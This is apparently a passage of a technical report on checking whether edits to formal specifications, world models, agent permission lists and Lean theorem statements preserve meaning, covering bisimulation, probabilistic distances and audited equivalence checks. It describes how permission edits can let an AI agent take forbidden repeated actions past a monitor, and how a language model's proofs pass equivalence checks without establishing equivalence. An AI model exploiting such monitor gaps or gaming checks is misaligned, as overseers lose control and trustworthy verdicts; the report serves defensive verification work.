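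The comparison doesn't cover the edits that Garavel made to a 967-line model from the University of Urbino before U0. Garavel renamed, moved, merged and split some of its events, added information to others, and changed how the attackers behave. Many of these edits changed the steps or their labels, so they did not preserve bisimilarity. The five versions agree with each other, but no equivalence check connects them to the Urbino model. An equivalence check also couldn't connect them to the original description of Algorand, which is in English and which Garavel found ambiguous in places.

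The result is also limited to two networks of four nodes. U2, for example, recognises malicious nodes by comparing each node's number with the number of honest nodes. An error in such a comparison might not affect the two tested networks but could affect one with three honest nodes and one malicious node. To cover networks of every size, someone would have to prove that the edits preserve bisimilarity in general.

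Checking more and larger networks soon becomes impractical because of *state explosion*. When parts run side by side, the number of combined states can be the product of the parts' state counts. The approved payment procedure has three states, but twenty independent copies of it have about 3.5 billion. Partition refinement is fast, but this is of limited help because its running time depends on the size of the combined system. Using a looser relation doesn't avoid the problem. Sawa (2012) summarises a proof, written with Petr Jančar, that for systems composed of interacting parts, deciding any relation between bisimilarity and trace inclusion takes exponential time in the worst case. A common way to postpone the explosion is to merge the bisimilar states of each part before combining the parts. Researchers have used compositional methods to explore Algorand networks of up to ten nodes, but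 Garavel reports comparing the five versions only for the two small networks.

Even the merged models are too large for a person to read. Garavel therefore hid all events except four, which record that the protocol received a block or decided on one, and merged the states that were branching bisimilar. This left a diagram small enough to check by eye. When there were at least as many honest nodes as the voting threshold, the protocol went on to accept or reject every block it received. With fewer honest nodes, the attackers got every block of a certain kind rejected. Hiding didn't help enough with another kind of event. The reduced models had only 25 to 50 states, but most of their steps were still internal, so Garavel used temporal logic formulas instead.

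### Permissions that get used up

A standard Cedar rule gives the same decision however often an AI agent repeats a request. Other permissions have a quota, such as "delete file B once". Each use changes what the agent may do next, so a list of such permissions is a transition system whose states record how much of each quota is left. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for such permissions and a method for comparing versions of them.

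In their main example, an agent has to delete A and B once each. The approved version has two permissions, in this order:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

For every deletion, the monitor goes down the list and charges the first permission that matches and has quota left. The proposed version extends permission 1 to cover "A or B". This seems to give the agent more freedom, but it also takes some away:

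| Deletions attempted | Approved version | Proposed version |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| A, then B | allowed | **blocked** |
| A, then A | blocked | **allowed** |

In the second row, deleting A now uses up permission 1, and permission 2 doesn't cover B. In the third row, the agent deletes A once under each permission. The edit therefore blocks a legitimate order of deletions and allows a forbidden repetition. Comparing only first requests would reveal no difference, because both versions allow either A or B to be deleted first.

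A better rule for choosing which permission to count a deletion against would not solve the problem in general. Suppose permission 1 covers A or B, permission 2 covers A or C, and the agent first deletes A. If the monitor counts this against permission 1, the agent can't delete B afterwards, and if it counts it against permission 2, the agent can't delete C. The monitor doesn't know which of the two the agent will need. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this observation to Barth and Mitchell, who studied licences for digital media in 2006.

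To show that an edit keeps every workflow, Shivakumar and colleagues look for a simulation in which the proposed version copies the approved one. A program suggests pairs of old and new quota counts, and Lean checks that the starting counts form a pair and that every permitted charge leads from one pair to another. In the example, the check fails after one step, the deletion of A. The approved version still has permission 1 left, while the proposed version has only permission 2. The agent can then delete B under the approved version but not under the proposed one, so no simulation can contain the starting pair.

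A simulation always exists for some kinds of edit, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same request. The tool recognises these edits by their form, so it doesn't have to search for a simulation.

The team tested the method on 51 edits. A separate program explored every possible workflow and found that 21 edits preserved all of them and 30 did not. The method certified all 21 (16 by their form and 5 with a simulation) and none of the 30. For each of the 30, the team replayed a workflow that the edit had broken. But the researchers wrote the edits themselves, and 24 of the 51 are just the possible orderings of four permissions. They acknowledge that the collection isn't representative and that the method may fail to certify other harmless edits, in which case the result is inconclusive.

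They also tried one edit from a real product, the AI app builder Dyad, which had raised its free quota from five messages to ten. The method certified the edit, but the model differs from the product in some respects. For example, it leaves out Dyad's quota refund for failed messages.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The monitor finishes each call before it starts the next, and every task starts with unused quotas.
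- Tools, content scanners and human reviewers give the same results under both versions.
- The Python code that translates the permissions and passes calls to the Lean program is correct, since nobody has proved that it is.
- Each tool has only the effects that its description declares. When the team registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor let an undeclared deletion through.

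A certificate shows only that the proposed version still allows everything the approved version did. It rules out a narrowing, but a safety review is mainly concerned with widenings. Shivakumar and colleagues tested six required workflows and a set of forbidden runs on edits to the A and B permissions, and the two questions turned out to be independent:

| Edit | Required workflows kept, out of 6 | Certified | Allows a forbidden run |
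|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two permissions | 6 | yes | no |
| Add a second permission to delete A | 6 | yes | **yes** |
| Remove the permission to delete A | 1 | no | no |
| Extend permission 1 to "A or B" | 4 | no | **yes** |

The second row shows the dangerous edit, which has a valid certificate but lets the agent delete A twice. The same problem occurred in a larger example, where an agent may send a report once, to one person. Raising the send quota to two preserved every workflow but allowed a second send if a reviewer approved it.

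Looking for a simulation in the other direction, with the approved version copying the proposed one, would detect widenings, but it would also reject every edit that gives the agent more authority on purpose. To tell these edits from dangerous ones, somebody has to write down which runs are forbidden. Shivakumar and colleagues do this and then search all workflows up to a fixed length, which misses any forbidden run that needs more events. In the report example, the search took 0.8 seconds for workflows of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight, because the number of cases grew from about 67,000 to 12 million.

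## Comparing models with probabilities and continuous quantities

World models contain measured numbers, such as the chance that a battery overheats in the next minute. Engineers revise these numbers when new data come in, so an approved world model and a proposed one will rarely match exactly. Ordinary bisimulation compares only which steps are possible. Ammann wants ARIA's toolkit to cover models with random steps and continuously varying quantities. For such models, a reviewer needs to know how much two versions differ.

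### Exact equivalence and the last decimal place

A *labelled Markov chain* is a transition system in which chance picks the next state, and each state carries a label that says what an observer sees there. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to probabilistic systems in 1989. A *probabilistic bisimulation* sorts the states into classes so that any two states s and t in the same class have the same label and

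P(s, C) = P(t, C) for every class C,

where P(s, C) is the probability that the next state after s lies in C. If the starting states of two versions are in the same class, every sequence of labels has exactly the same probability in both.

This check is fast because partition refinement still works if the program splits blocks by probability. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* that PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, sorted 352,535 states in 0.57 seconds.

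Bisimilarity requires exact equality. Suppose a world model has two states, "safe" and "harm". At each step, it moves from "safe" to "harm" with probability p, and it never returns. If the approved version has p = 0.0011, the two versions' "safe" states aren't bisimilar whether the proposed version has p = 0.0010, 0.00110000001 or 0.5. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) object in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2004, that the numbers in such models usually come from experiments or rough estimates, so whether two states count as bisimilar can depend on noise.

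### A risk limit and a thin margin

Suppose the specification limits the probability of harm within ten steps to 1%. With a per-step risk of p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

| World model | Per-step risk | Risk over ten steps | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.0011 | 1.095% | refused |
| Proposed | 0.0010 | 0.996% | admitted |

Only the world model has changed, but that changes the specification's meaning, and the verifier now accepts a controller it used to reject. Comparing the specification's text, syntax tree or formula would show no difference.

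The new estimate may well be right. But if it comes from 100,000 independent steps, its standard error is about 0.0001, as large as the revision itself, so the same controller could be refused one month and admitted the next by chance.

To bound the effect of such a revision, a reviewer can use *ε-bisimulation*, which allows a small mismatch at every step. It is a symmetric relation R between states with the same label. For every related pair s and t, and every set T of states, it requires

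P(t, R(T)) ≥ P(s, T) − ε,

where R(T) contains all states related to a member of T. So t has to match any move of s, but the probability may fall short by ε. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the probability of any property of the first k steps then differs by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε.

Here ε is 0.0001 and k is 10, so the bound is 0.1 percentage points. The actual shift is 0.099 points, so the bound is nearly tight. Although the two models lead to opposite verdicts on the controller, they are hard to tell apart by observation. Bian and Abate's results also imply that someone who sees a ten-step run from one of the models, picked by a fair coin, can correctly guess which model produced it with a probability of at most 50.05%.

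This happens because the controller was 0.095 points above the limit. The tolerance of 0.1 points is larger than that margin, so a revision that counts as negligible can still bring the controller below the limit. A tolerance is safe only if it is smaller than the margin to the threshold. If the team had accepted only per-step changes below 0.00009, the bound would have been 0.09 points and the controller would have stayed above the limit. The revised controller is about 0.0045 points below the limit, so a per-step risk of 0.001005 would exceed the limit again.

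Thin margins are likely in practice. If training rewards a controller for earning more, and earning more means taking more risk, the controller will tend to end up just under whatever limit the verifier enforces. (Even tolerances that are safe one at a time can add up over many edits.)

Computing the largest ε-bisimulation takes time proportional to n⁷ for n states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by 128. Bian and Abate show that a simpler definition, which only requires the probabilities of moving into each set to differ by at most ε, is too weak. Under that definition, the chance of reaching a given state could differ by almost 1 after two steps, however small ε is.

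### Distances for runs of any length

The bound kε becomes useless for long runs. Josée Desharnais and colleagues introduced a distance in 1999 that covers runs of any length. It rests on *couplings*. A coupling of two probability distributions matches the possible next states of s with those of t, so that all the probability on each side is used up. The *bisimilarity distance* is the smallest function d that satisfies

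d(s, t) = 1 if the labels differ, and otherwise

d(s, t) = the minimum, over all couplings ω, of Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v).

The distance is the probability that the two systems ever show different labels if we run them together and match their random choices as well as possible.

For the battery, the best coupling sends both versions to "harm" with probability 0.0010 and keeps both "safe" with probability 0.9989. With the remaining probability of 0.0001, only the approved version reaches "harm". So d = 0.0001 + 0.9989 · d, which gives d = 1/11, or about 9%.

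A distance of zero means that the states are bisimilar. A small distance guarantees that every property in a rich logic, including "harm happens eventually", has nearly the same probability in both versions. But a distance of 9% is little help in checking a 1% limit over ten steps, because the distance also has to cover much longer runs, where the two versions differ more. After 1,000 steps, their probabilities of harm differ by 3.5 percentage points.

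For this model, the distance equals the change in risk divided by the larger of the two risks. If harm is impossible in the approved version and has a one-in-a-billion chance per step in the proposed one, the distance is 1, the maximum. That is correct for endless runs, since harm never happens in the approved version and is certain to happen eventually in the proposed one. But it means that an arbitrarily small change can raise the distance from 0 to 1.

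The 2025 paper by Fatmi and colleagues identifies pairs of states that are safe from such jumps. Two states are *robustly bisimilar* if some coupling makes the two runs meet in the very same state with probability 1. Otherwise, the runs may stay forever in two different states that merely look alike, and if a change to the model adds even a tiny chance of leaving one of those states, the run eventually leaves it. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) prove that any bisimilar pair that is not robustly bisimilar can jump. They extend the result to pairs at any distance d, where jumps are impossible exactly when some coupling makes the runs meet with probability 1 − d. A program can check this condition in polynomial time.

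Both papers report run times on a laptop with 16 GB of memory:

| Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find bisimilar states | 352,535 | 0.57 seconds |
| Find robustly bisimilar states | 115,710 | 153 seconds |
| | 111,294 | 49 minutes |
| Compute exact distances | 143 | 156 seconds |
| | 173 | 22 seconds |
| Find the distances that can jump | 143 | 253 seconds |
| | 173 | 18 seconds |

So exact distances are feasible only for models about a thousand times smaller than those the yes-or-no checks can handle. Running time also depends heavily on the model's structure, as the two rows for distances show.

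Fragile equivalences were common in some models. In the 111,294-state model, which describes an anonymity protocol, ordinary bisimilarity merges the states into 81, but robust bisimilarity leaves 38,770. In the 173-state model, the distance can jump for almost 92% of all pairs. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the researchers allow a revision to add steps that are impossible in the model, and an engineer may know that some of those steps can't happen. The researchers plan to study revisions that don't change which steps are possible.

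A reviewer can verify that a distance is *at most* some value without trusting the program that computed it. The reviewer needs only a table of claimed distances with one coupling for each pair. A simple program then checks that the right-hand side of the definition never exceeds the claimed value. For the battery, the whole check is the line 0.0001 + 0.9989 · (1/11) = 1/11.

*Constructing Witnesses for Lower Bounds on Behavioural Distances* (Turkenburg, Beohar and colleagues, 2025) gives a different method for certifying that two versions are *at least* some distance apart. Its proof rules start from states with different labels and work backwards, one step at a time. Every bound proved this way is true, and the bounds can get arbitrarily close to the actual distance. The rules work even for some models with infinitely many states, since each proof involves only finitely many. A program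 can also turn the proof into a formula whose values for the two versions differ by at least the proved amount, which gives the reviewer a witness. The proofs can be long, though. For the battery, one step of unfolding proves a distance of 0.0001, and proving even half the actual distance of 1/11 takes about 630 steps.

### Models in which the controller chooses

A Markov chain describes a system whose controller is already fixed. A *Markov decision process* leaves the choice of action open. For each state s and action a, it gives a distribution Pₐ(s) over next states and a numerical reward rₐ(s). Ferns and colleagues define the distance between two states as the smallest function that satisfies

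d(s, t) = maxₐ ( c_R · |rₐ(s) − rₐ(t)| + c_T · K(Pₐ(s), Pₐ(t)) ),

where K is the cost of the best coupling, as in the previous definition, and c_R and c_T are weights that add up to at most 1. The maximum means that two states are close only if they respond similarly to *every* action.

Let V(s) be the highest total reward that any controller can collect from s, if a reward one step later counts only γ times as much. Ferns and colleagues prove that

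c_R · |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t), provided γ is at most c_T.

For a safety review, the "reward" can be set to 1 at the moment of harm and 0 otherwise. V is then the worst discounted harm that any controller could cause, and a small distance guarantees that this value is similar in both versions. With γ = c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1, a distance of 0.001 means the two values differ by at most 0.01.

Discounting prevents the sudden jumps, because events in the distant future hardly matter. But it also makes harm ten steps away count only about a third as much as immediate harm, whereas a limit on plain probability doesn't discount at all. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) develops distances that also bound undiscounted totals, provided these are finite.

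Ferns and colleagues originally put the number of operations in each round of approximation at about |A| · |S|⁴ · log |S|, for a model with |S| states and |A| actions. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) gives |S|⁵ instead of |S|⁴ and concludes that large models need faster approximations. A cruder distance, which treats all states that aren't bisimilar as equally far apart, took 100 to 10,000 times less computing time in the original experiments, which used a grid of only 25 cells.

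### Continuous quantities

Temperatures and currents raise the same problem without any randomness. As Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, point out, exact bisimulation requires identical observations, which is too restrictive for models of the physical world. They relax it by allowing a *precision* ε. An ε-approximate bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems such that, for every related pair x and y,

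- the observations of x and y differ by at most ε, and
- each system can match every move of the other so that the resulting states are related again.

If the starting states are related, every run of one version has a counterpart in the other that stays within ε of it at all times. When ε = 0, the relation is an ordinary bisimulation.

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate bisimulation relations for constrained linear systems*, find such a relation by looking for a *bisimulation function*, a function of both states that is never smaller than the difference in observations and doesn't grow as the systems evolve. Suppose a battery loses 10% of its excess temperature per minute, and the proposed model includes up to 0.05 degrees of heating per minute that the approved one leaves out. Let e be the temperature difference between the two models under the same charging current. Cooling shrinks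 e at a rate of 0.1 · e per minute, and the extra heating widens it by at most 0.05 per minute. At e = 0.5, cooling offsets even the maximum extra heating, so models that start within half a degree of each other stay within half a degree.

The threshold lesson applies here too. A proof that the battery stays below 44.5 degrees in the approved model guarantees that it stays below 45 in the proposed one, but a proof that it stays below 45 in the approved model guarantees only that it stays below 45.5 in the proposed one.

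No single formula gives the amount of computation needed, because the hard part is finding the function. For sufficiently stable systems, a program can also build a finite model that is ε-close to the continuous one. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) explains that a controller designed for such a finite model can be converted automatically into one for the original. But finite models grow quickly with the number of quantities. Dividing a 100-degree range into half-degree cells gives 200 cells for one temperature and 1.6 billion for four.

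### Comparing the controllers that each version admits

In all these cases, a specification has a definite meaning only together with a world model. We can therefore compare two versions by the sets of controllers they admit. An edit to the specification, the world model or both is a widening if it admits a controller that was previously excluded.

Here the specification still sets a limit of 1% over ten steps, and new data change the risk estimates for two of three controllers:

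| Controller | Per-step risk, old → new | Ten-step risk, old → new | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow charging | 0.0005 → 0.0005 | 0.50% → 0.50% | still admitted |
| Fast charging | 0.0011 → 0.0010 | 1.09% → 0.996% | **newly admitted** |
| Night charging | 0.0009 → 0.0012 | 0.90% → 1.19% | newly refused |

The two versions are incomparable, although one line of text states the limit in both.

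Nobody can list every possible controller, but a bound on the distance between the world models can cover them all. Bian and Abate note that their results carry over to decision processes if the bound holds for every way of choosing actions. If no per-step probability changes by more than 0.0003, whatever the controller does, the ten-step risk of any controller changes by at most 0.3 percentage points. If the verifier uses the new model with a limit of 0.7%, every controller it admits also satisfied the 1% limit under the old model, so the revision can't admit a controller that was previously excluded. Fast charging stays excluded until somebody decides that the new estimate is good enough to rely on.

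The stricter limit also rejects some harmless controllers, such as one with a risk of 0.8% in both models. However, it is often easier to check. As discussed earlier, no program can decide in general whether one probabilistic automaton ever gives a higher probability than another. The stricter limit requires only an upper bound on the increase, which a program can often compute even when the exact question is undecidable.

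### Distances between temporal-logic specifications

Sometimes the world model stays the same and a threshold in the specification moves. *Signal temporal logic* describes how measured quantities may vary over time, for example "for the next 20 steps, x stays between 0.2 and 0.4". Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae*, define two distances between such formulas. For a proposed version Q and an approved version P, the first is

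D(Q, P) = the maximum, over signals s allowed by Q, of the distance from s to the nearest signal allowed by P.

The distance between two signals is their largest gap at any one time. D(Q, P) is zero exactly when Q allows nothing that P forbids, so it shows whether Q widens P and by how much. If an edit raises a temperature limit from 45 degrees in P to 46 in Q, D(Q, P) is 1 degree and D(P, Q) is zero.

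The second distance measures the area in which the two versions disagree, averaged over time. It can rank edits quite differently, as two of their formulas show:

| Edit to "x stays between 0.2 and 0.4 for steps 0 to 20" | Largest gap | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the upper limit to 0.44 throughout | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Raise it to 0.44 from step 12, and leave step 11 unrestricted | 0.6 | 0.036 |

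The second edit lets x take any value at step 11, but by the average, it is the smaller change, partly because the area calculation treats an unrestricted moment as if it allowed no values. The largest gap is the better measure for a safety review.

Madsen and colleagues compute it with integer programming, which can take exponential time. Their example with seven short formulas ran almost instantly. The area method took a few seconds for formulas with a few dozen conditions. The methods require a fixed time horizon and conditions that each compare one quantity with a constant.

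They also state that a signal that satisfies a formula with a margin of ε satisfies every formula within distance ε. This holds if the allowed signals form a region without gaps or dents, but fails for some formulas with "or". Suppose a cooling fan may run at up to 3,000 revolutions per minute, and an edit bans speeds between 1,000 and 1,020 because they cause vibrations. Every banned speed is within 10 revolutions of a permitted one, so the distance between the versions is only 10. A fan running at 1,010 satisfied the old version with a margin of 1,010, but it violates the new one. Removing the ban would be worse for safety, yet it also counts as a change of 10, however dangerous the vibrations are.

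Comparing margins directly avoids this. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) defines a distance based on *robustness*, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. If two formulas' scores never differ by more than ε, any signal that satisfies one with a margin above ε also satisfies the other. At 1,010 revolutions, adding the ban drops the fan's score from 1,010 to −10, so the difference is obvious. However, the distance is computed over only a chosen collection of signals, so the comparison can miss the edit if the fan never passes through the banned speeds in any of them.

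## Comparing theorem statements in a proof assistant

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a specification can be the statement of a theorem. Lean's core program, the *kernel*, checks a proof only against the statement as written. If an edit changes the statement so that it no longer expresses what its author meant, the kernel still accepts any correct proof of the new statement.

Lean can also help compare two versions, because a prover can try to derive each from the other. Most research on this concerns *autoformalization*, in which language models translate mathematical prose into formal statements. Researchers compare the model's translation (the candidate) with a trusted one (the reference). When somebody edits a specification, the approved version can serve as the reference and the proposed version as the candidate. The experiments described here tested translations, though, not edits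 to safety specifications.

### Any two theorems are equivalent

Lean can prove that "5 is a prime number" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other, even though they mean different things. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains proofs of both, so a proof of "if 5 is prime, then the square root of 2 is irrational" can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that this problem gets worse as provers get stronger, because a stronger prover can prove that more pairs of unrelated statements imply each other.

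This could hide a dangerous edit. Let K be the battery's present controller, and suppose that K never charges a hot battery:

Approved: K never charges a hot battery.

Proposed: K never charges a hot battery while the alarm works.

Both statements are theorems, so they are equivalent. But if the operator later replaces K, the proposed version would accept a controller that charges hot batteries whenever the alarm is broken.

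To avoid the problem, the team can leave the behaviour open instead of naming a particular controller. In Lean, each version would be a definition that takes a run r and gives a statement about it. The check for widenings is then

for every run r, Proposed(r) → Approved(r)

A proof of equivalence has to cover every run, including those that K never produces. A run in which a hot battery charges while the alarm is broken satisfies the proposed version but not the approved one, so the two versions can't be proved equivalent. Program specifications often have this form already, with one condition on the input x and another on x and the output y. Dai and colleagues define the meaning of such a specification as the set of input–output pairs it admits. Cedar's permission rules also avoid the problem, because the request is a free input.

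Some parts of a specification have no natural free variable. For example, a world model might depend on the claim that its temperature equations have exactly one solution. If someone replaced this claim with an easier theorem, a reviewer could still prove the two statements equivalent and miss the change. Reviewers need a stricter relation than equivalence for such statements.

### Lean's built-in equality is too strict

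Two expressions are *definitionally equal* if Lean can make them identical by computing, unfolding definitions and similar mechanical steps. The statements "1 + 1 = 2" and "2 = 2" are definitionally equal, but "x + y = z" and "y + x = z" aren't, because Lean needs a theorem to show that the order of addition doesn't matter. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. For a natural number n, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n but 0 + n isn't, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number.

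*Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) measured what share of correct translations this test recognises. The share was 36% for a set of competition problems and 6% for a set of undergraduate exercises, so a reviewer who relied on the test would have to inspect many harmless rewordings.

### BEq and BEq+

Liu and colleagues designed BEq, short for "bidirectional extended definitional equivalence", to lie between these extremes. BEq takes one statement as given, with a placeholder instead of a proof, and has a language model try to derive the other from it. It then repeats this in the other direction. The model may use only eleven of Lean's proof commands, which should be enough to reword a statement but not to prove a hard theorem from scratch.

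In one example, the reference assumes that a finite group has an even number of elements, and the candidate assumes that this number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. One command finds the library fact that connects the two conditions, and another applies the given statement. On 200 expert-labelled pairs, every pair BEq accepted was equivalent, and 90.5% of all its verdicts were correct.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the language model with a fixed list of strategies. Their method, BEq+, needs only an ordinary processor. In each direction it tries the following, in order:

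1. Prove the goal directly from the given statement.
2. Match the conclusions of the two statements, then derive the given statement's assumptions from the goal's.
3. Derive the given statement's conclusion as an intermediate result, then use it to finish the proof.

The first strategy blocks Lean's search command from using other library theorems, because the command would otherwise accept unrelated true statements as equivalent.

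ProofNetVerif is a collection of 3,752 pairs of theorem statements, each pairing a reference with a model-written candidate, and humans labelled whether the two are equivalent. BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the pairs labelled equivalent, a measure called *recall*. The first strategy alone accepted 30.9%. *Precision*, the other usual measure, is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent. Low precision is worse than low recall for a safety check, because the check then accepts some real changes as harmless.

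BEq+ can still accept a pair without using one statement to prove the other. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference theorem states that any two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside two disjoint open sets. The candidate states only the trivial fact that two closed sets are disjoint if their intersection is empty. To prove the reference from the candidate, BEq+ gets disjointness from the reference's own assumption and then applies a library theorem that proves the rest. The candidate's name appears in the proof script but not in the proof that the kernel checks.

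### SemantEq's four kinds of step

SemantEq (October 2026) allows only a fixed set of steps for turning one theorem statement into another. Two statements count as the same if each can be turned into the other through a chain of these steps.

| Kind of step | Example | Always reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | h → ¬c becomes ¬(h ∧ c) | yes |
| Bridge rewriting | "n is even" becomes "n leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2" | yes |
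| Change of variables | "for every temperature t, the alarm works at t" becomes "the alarm works at 45 degrees" | no |
| Structural weakening | "the charger stops and the alarm sounds" becomes "the charger stops" | no |

A rearrangement must keep the same basic statements, and the truth of the whole statement must depend on each of them. Adding "and 4 = 4" therefore does not count as a rearrangement.

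A *bridge* is a library theorem whose conclusion is an equation or an "if and only if". Every such theorem in Mathlib counts, except laws of pure logic, so nobody has to choose bridges by hand. Li and colleagues assume that these theorems connect different ways of saying the same thing, but acknowledge that Mathlib doesn't always meet this ideal.

A change of variables either fills in a variable or adds a new one. Combined with bridges, it can turn a statement about natural numbers into one about non-negative integers. Weakening can also add an alternative with "or", replace a particular object with "there is an object", add an assumption, or remove one that the others already imply.

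Every step preserves implication, so a chain from P to Q proves that P implies Q. The last two kinds of step can lose information, so SemantEq also requires a separate chain from Q to P. A single chain is still useful to a reviewer, because a chain from the proposed version to the approved one shows that the proposed version is at least as strong.

A competition problem shows how a chain differs from an ordinary proof. The reference states that the average of 90 numbers, calculated from sines, has a certain value. It divides the sum by 90, while the candidate divides each term by 90. Two bridges about division connect the statements without proving that the average has this value. A strong prover could also establish the equivalence by proving each statement separately, but it could do that for any other pair of theorems.

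The definition has a gap because a bridge may have conditions, such as "if A, then u = v", and A may be proved using the library. Li and colleagues note that such bridges can connect any two statements that can be proved equivalent using the library. Their programs therefore restrict the bridges further and check how each proof uses the given statement.

### Auditing the finished proof

Lean turns a proof script into a *proof term*, a fully explicit version of the proof. Li and colleagues' first program, SemantEq-Eval, searches for chains without a language model. It runs one audit before the search and three on any proof it finds. To see what each audit contributes, the team removed them in turn and ran the program on 100 pairs that were not equivalent.

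| Version of the check | What the removed audit would have refused | Pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All audits | | 0 |
| Without the relevance audit | goals with a new part that the program can prove without the given statement | 19 |
| Without proof-term grading | library facts other than bridges and a few basic kinds | 8 |
| Without the explosion check | proofs that derive a contradiction and conclude the goal from it | 3 |
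| Without the replay | proofs that still work after the given statement is removed | 2 |
| Without all four | | 35 |
| BEq+ | | 54 |

The figures don't show how common such failures are in practice, because the team constructed half of these pairs to trigger them and included every pair that BEq+ had wrongly accepted in the main test.

The main test used 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif:

| | SemantEq-Eval: precision | SemantEq-Eval: recall | BEq+: precision | BEq+: recall |
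|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100% | 51.4% | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised labels | 100% | 65.6% | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The team revised the labels by changing 102 pairs from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". It reviewed 88 of them because SemantEq-Eval had never accepted them and a second program had certified at most one direction. Relabelling such pairs could only raise SemantEq-Eval's recall. The original labels therefore give the fairer comparison, and with them SemantEq-Eval's lead in recall is 2.6 percentage points instead of 3.8. The difference in precision matters more, since BEq+ wrongly accepted eight pairs even under the original labels and SemantEq-Eval wrongly accepted none. However, in a part of the collection that the team didn't score, SemantEq-Eval wrongly accepted a candidate with an extra, unused ordering on a space.

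Giving SemantEq-Eval almost nine times as much computing time found at most three more pairs. Many of the pairs it misses require a new object or a new link between the two statements, and the search isn't designed to produce either.

### A language model as the prover

A language model can take these missing steps, but it can also find proofs that have little to do with whether two statements match. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with four prompts on 511 pairs, of which 407 were equivalent and 104 were not under the revised labels. In one prompt they asked for the shortest proof that Lean would accept, and in another they required only a correct proof. With these two prompts, the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, respectively.

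One such pair concerns the centre of a group, the set of elements that commute with every element. The reference states that the centre of a product of two groups has the same structure as the product of their centres. The candidate states that the two are equal as sets. To prove the candidate, the model named part of the reference but never used that part again, and cited a library theorem that already states the candidate.

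In another pair, the reference covers partially ordered sets, where some elements may not be comparable, while the candidate covers only sets where every two elements are comparable. The reference is more general, but the model still derived it from the candidate by applying the candidate to logical propositions ordered by implication.

The team's second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, rejects both proofs. It accepts proofs from any source, reads the proof term, and requires every part of the proof to use the given statement. It also checks which objects the proof applies the given statement to, and it rejects the trick with propositions because those propositions never appear in the goal. With the best prompt, which told the model to carry the given statement over into the goal, the audit certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs. SemantEq-Eval had accepted 266 and BEq+ 245.

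The audit certified none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs in both directions under any prompt. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because 88 of them are the relabelled pairs, which the team had reviewed partly because the audit certified at most one direction, so the audit couldn't have failed on them. Still, people confirmed that the statements differ, and the model's proofs show that Lean accepting a proof in each direction is little evidence of equivalence.

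SemantEq's criterion can also be stricter than a reviewer wants. In one pair, the reference covers only positive-valued functions, while the candidate covers all real-valued functions and includes positivity in its conclusion. Somebody had proved the two equivalent by hand, but the proofs still failed the audit after four rounds of revision. The team decided that the candidate made an additional claim and relabelled the pair. When they moved positivity from the conclusion to the assumptions, the audit certified both directions. For a safety specification, a person would have to decide whether such a move matters, as it did in the temperature sensor contract.

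### Comparing definitions and rules as well

A theorem's meaning depends on both its statement and the definitions the statement uses, such as what counts as "hot", so a comparison of two versions has to cover both.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, faced this problem when they translated most of a logic textbook into Lean, which took over 4,000 declarations. To test language models on parts of this translation, they built a checker that compares each declaration with its counterpart:

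| Declaration | What the checker compares | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | the defining expression | definitional equality, or a proof by Lean's automatic command *grind* |
| Theorem | the statement, without its proof | the same |
| Inductive type, defined by listing its *constructors* (the ways to build its elements) | the constructors' names | the same names, in any order |
| Constructor | its type, including any conditions | definitional equality only |

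The checker requires both versions to use the same names, so each task gives the model a template with the names filled in. For an edited specification, a team would first have to match any renamed declarations. The test for theorems may also be too loose, since two unrelated statements could pass as equivalent if *grind* can prove both.

The strict test for constructors is useful because one missing condition can make a whole set of rules unsound. One rule in the textbook says that if a property is proved for an arbitrary object y, it holds for every object, provided the proof doesn't rely on any assumption about y. Without that condition, someone could assume "y is prime" and conclude "every number is prime". An AI agent omitted the condition from the Lean version, and Lean accepted the definition. The agent then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof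 was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert found the cause. Comparing the constructor with a correct earlier version would have revealed the missing condition immediately.

### When no proof turns up

Even with the best prompt, SemantEq-ProofAudit left 77 of the 407 equivalent pairs uncertified. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates program specifications written by language models, therefore classifies a failed BEq+ search as inconclusive. It also records timeouts and unsupported formats as missing results rather than scoring them zero.

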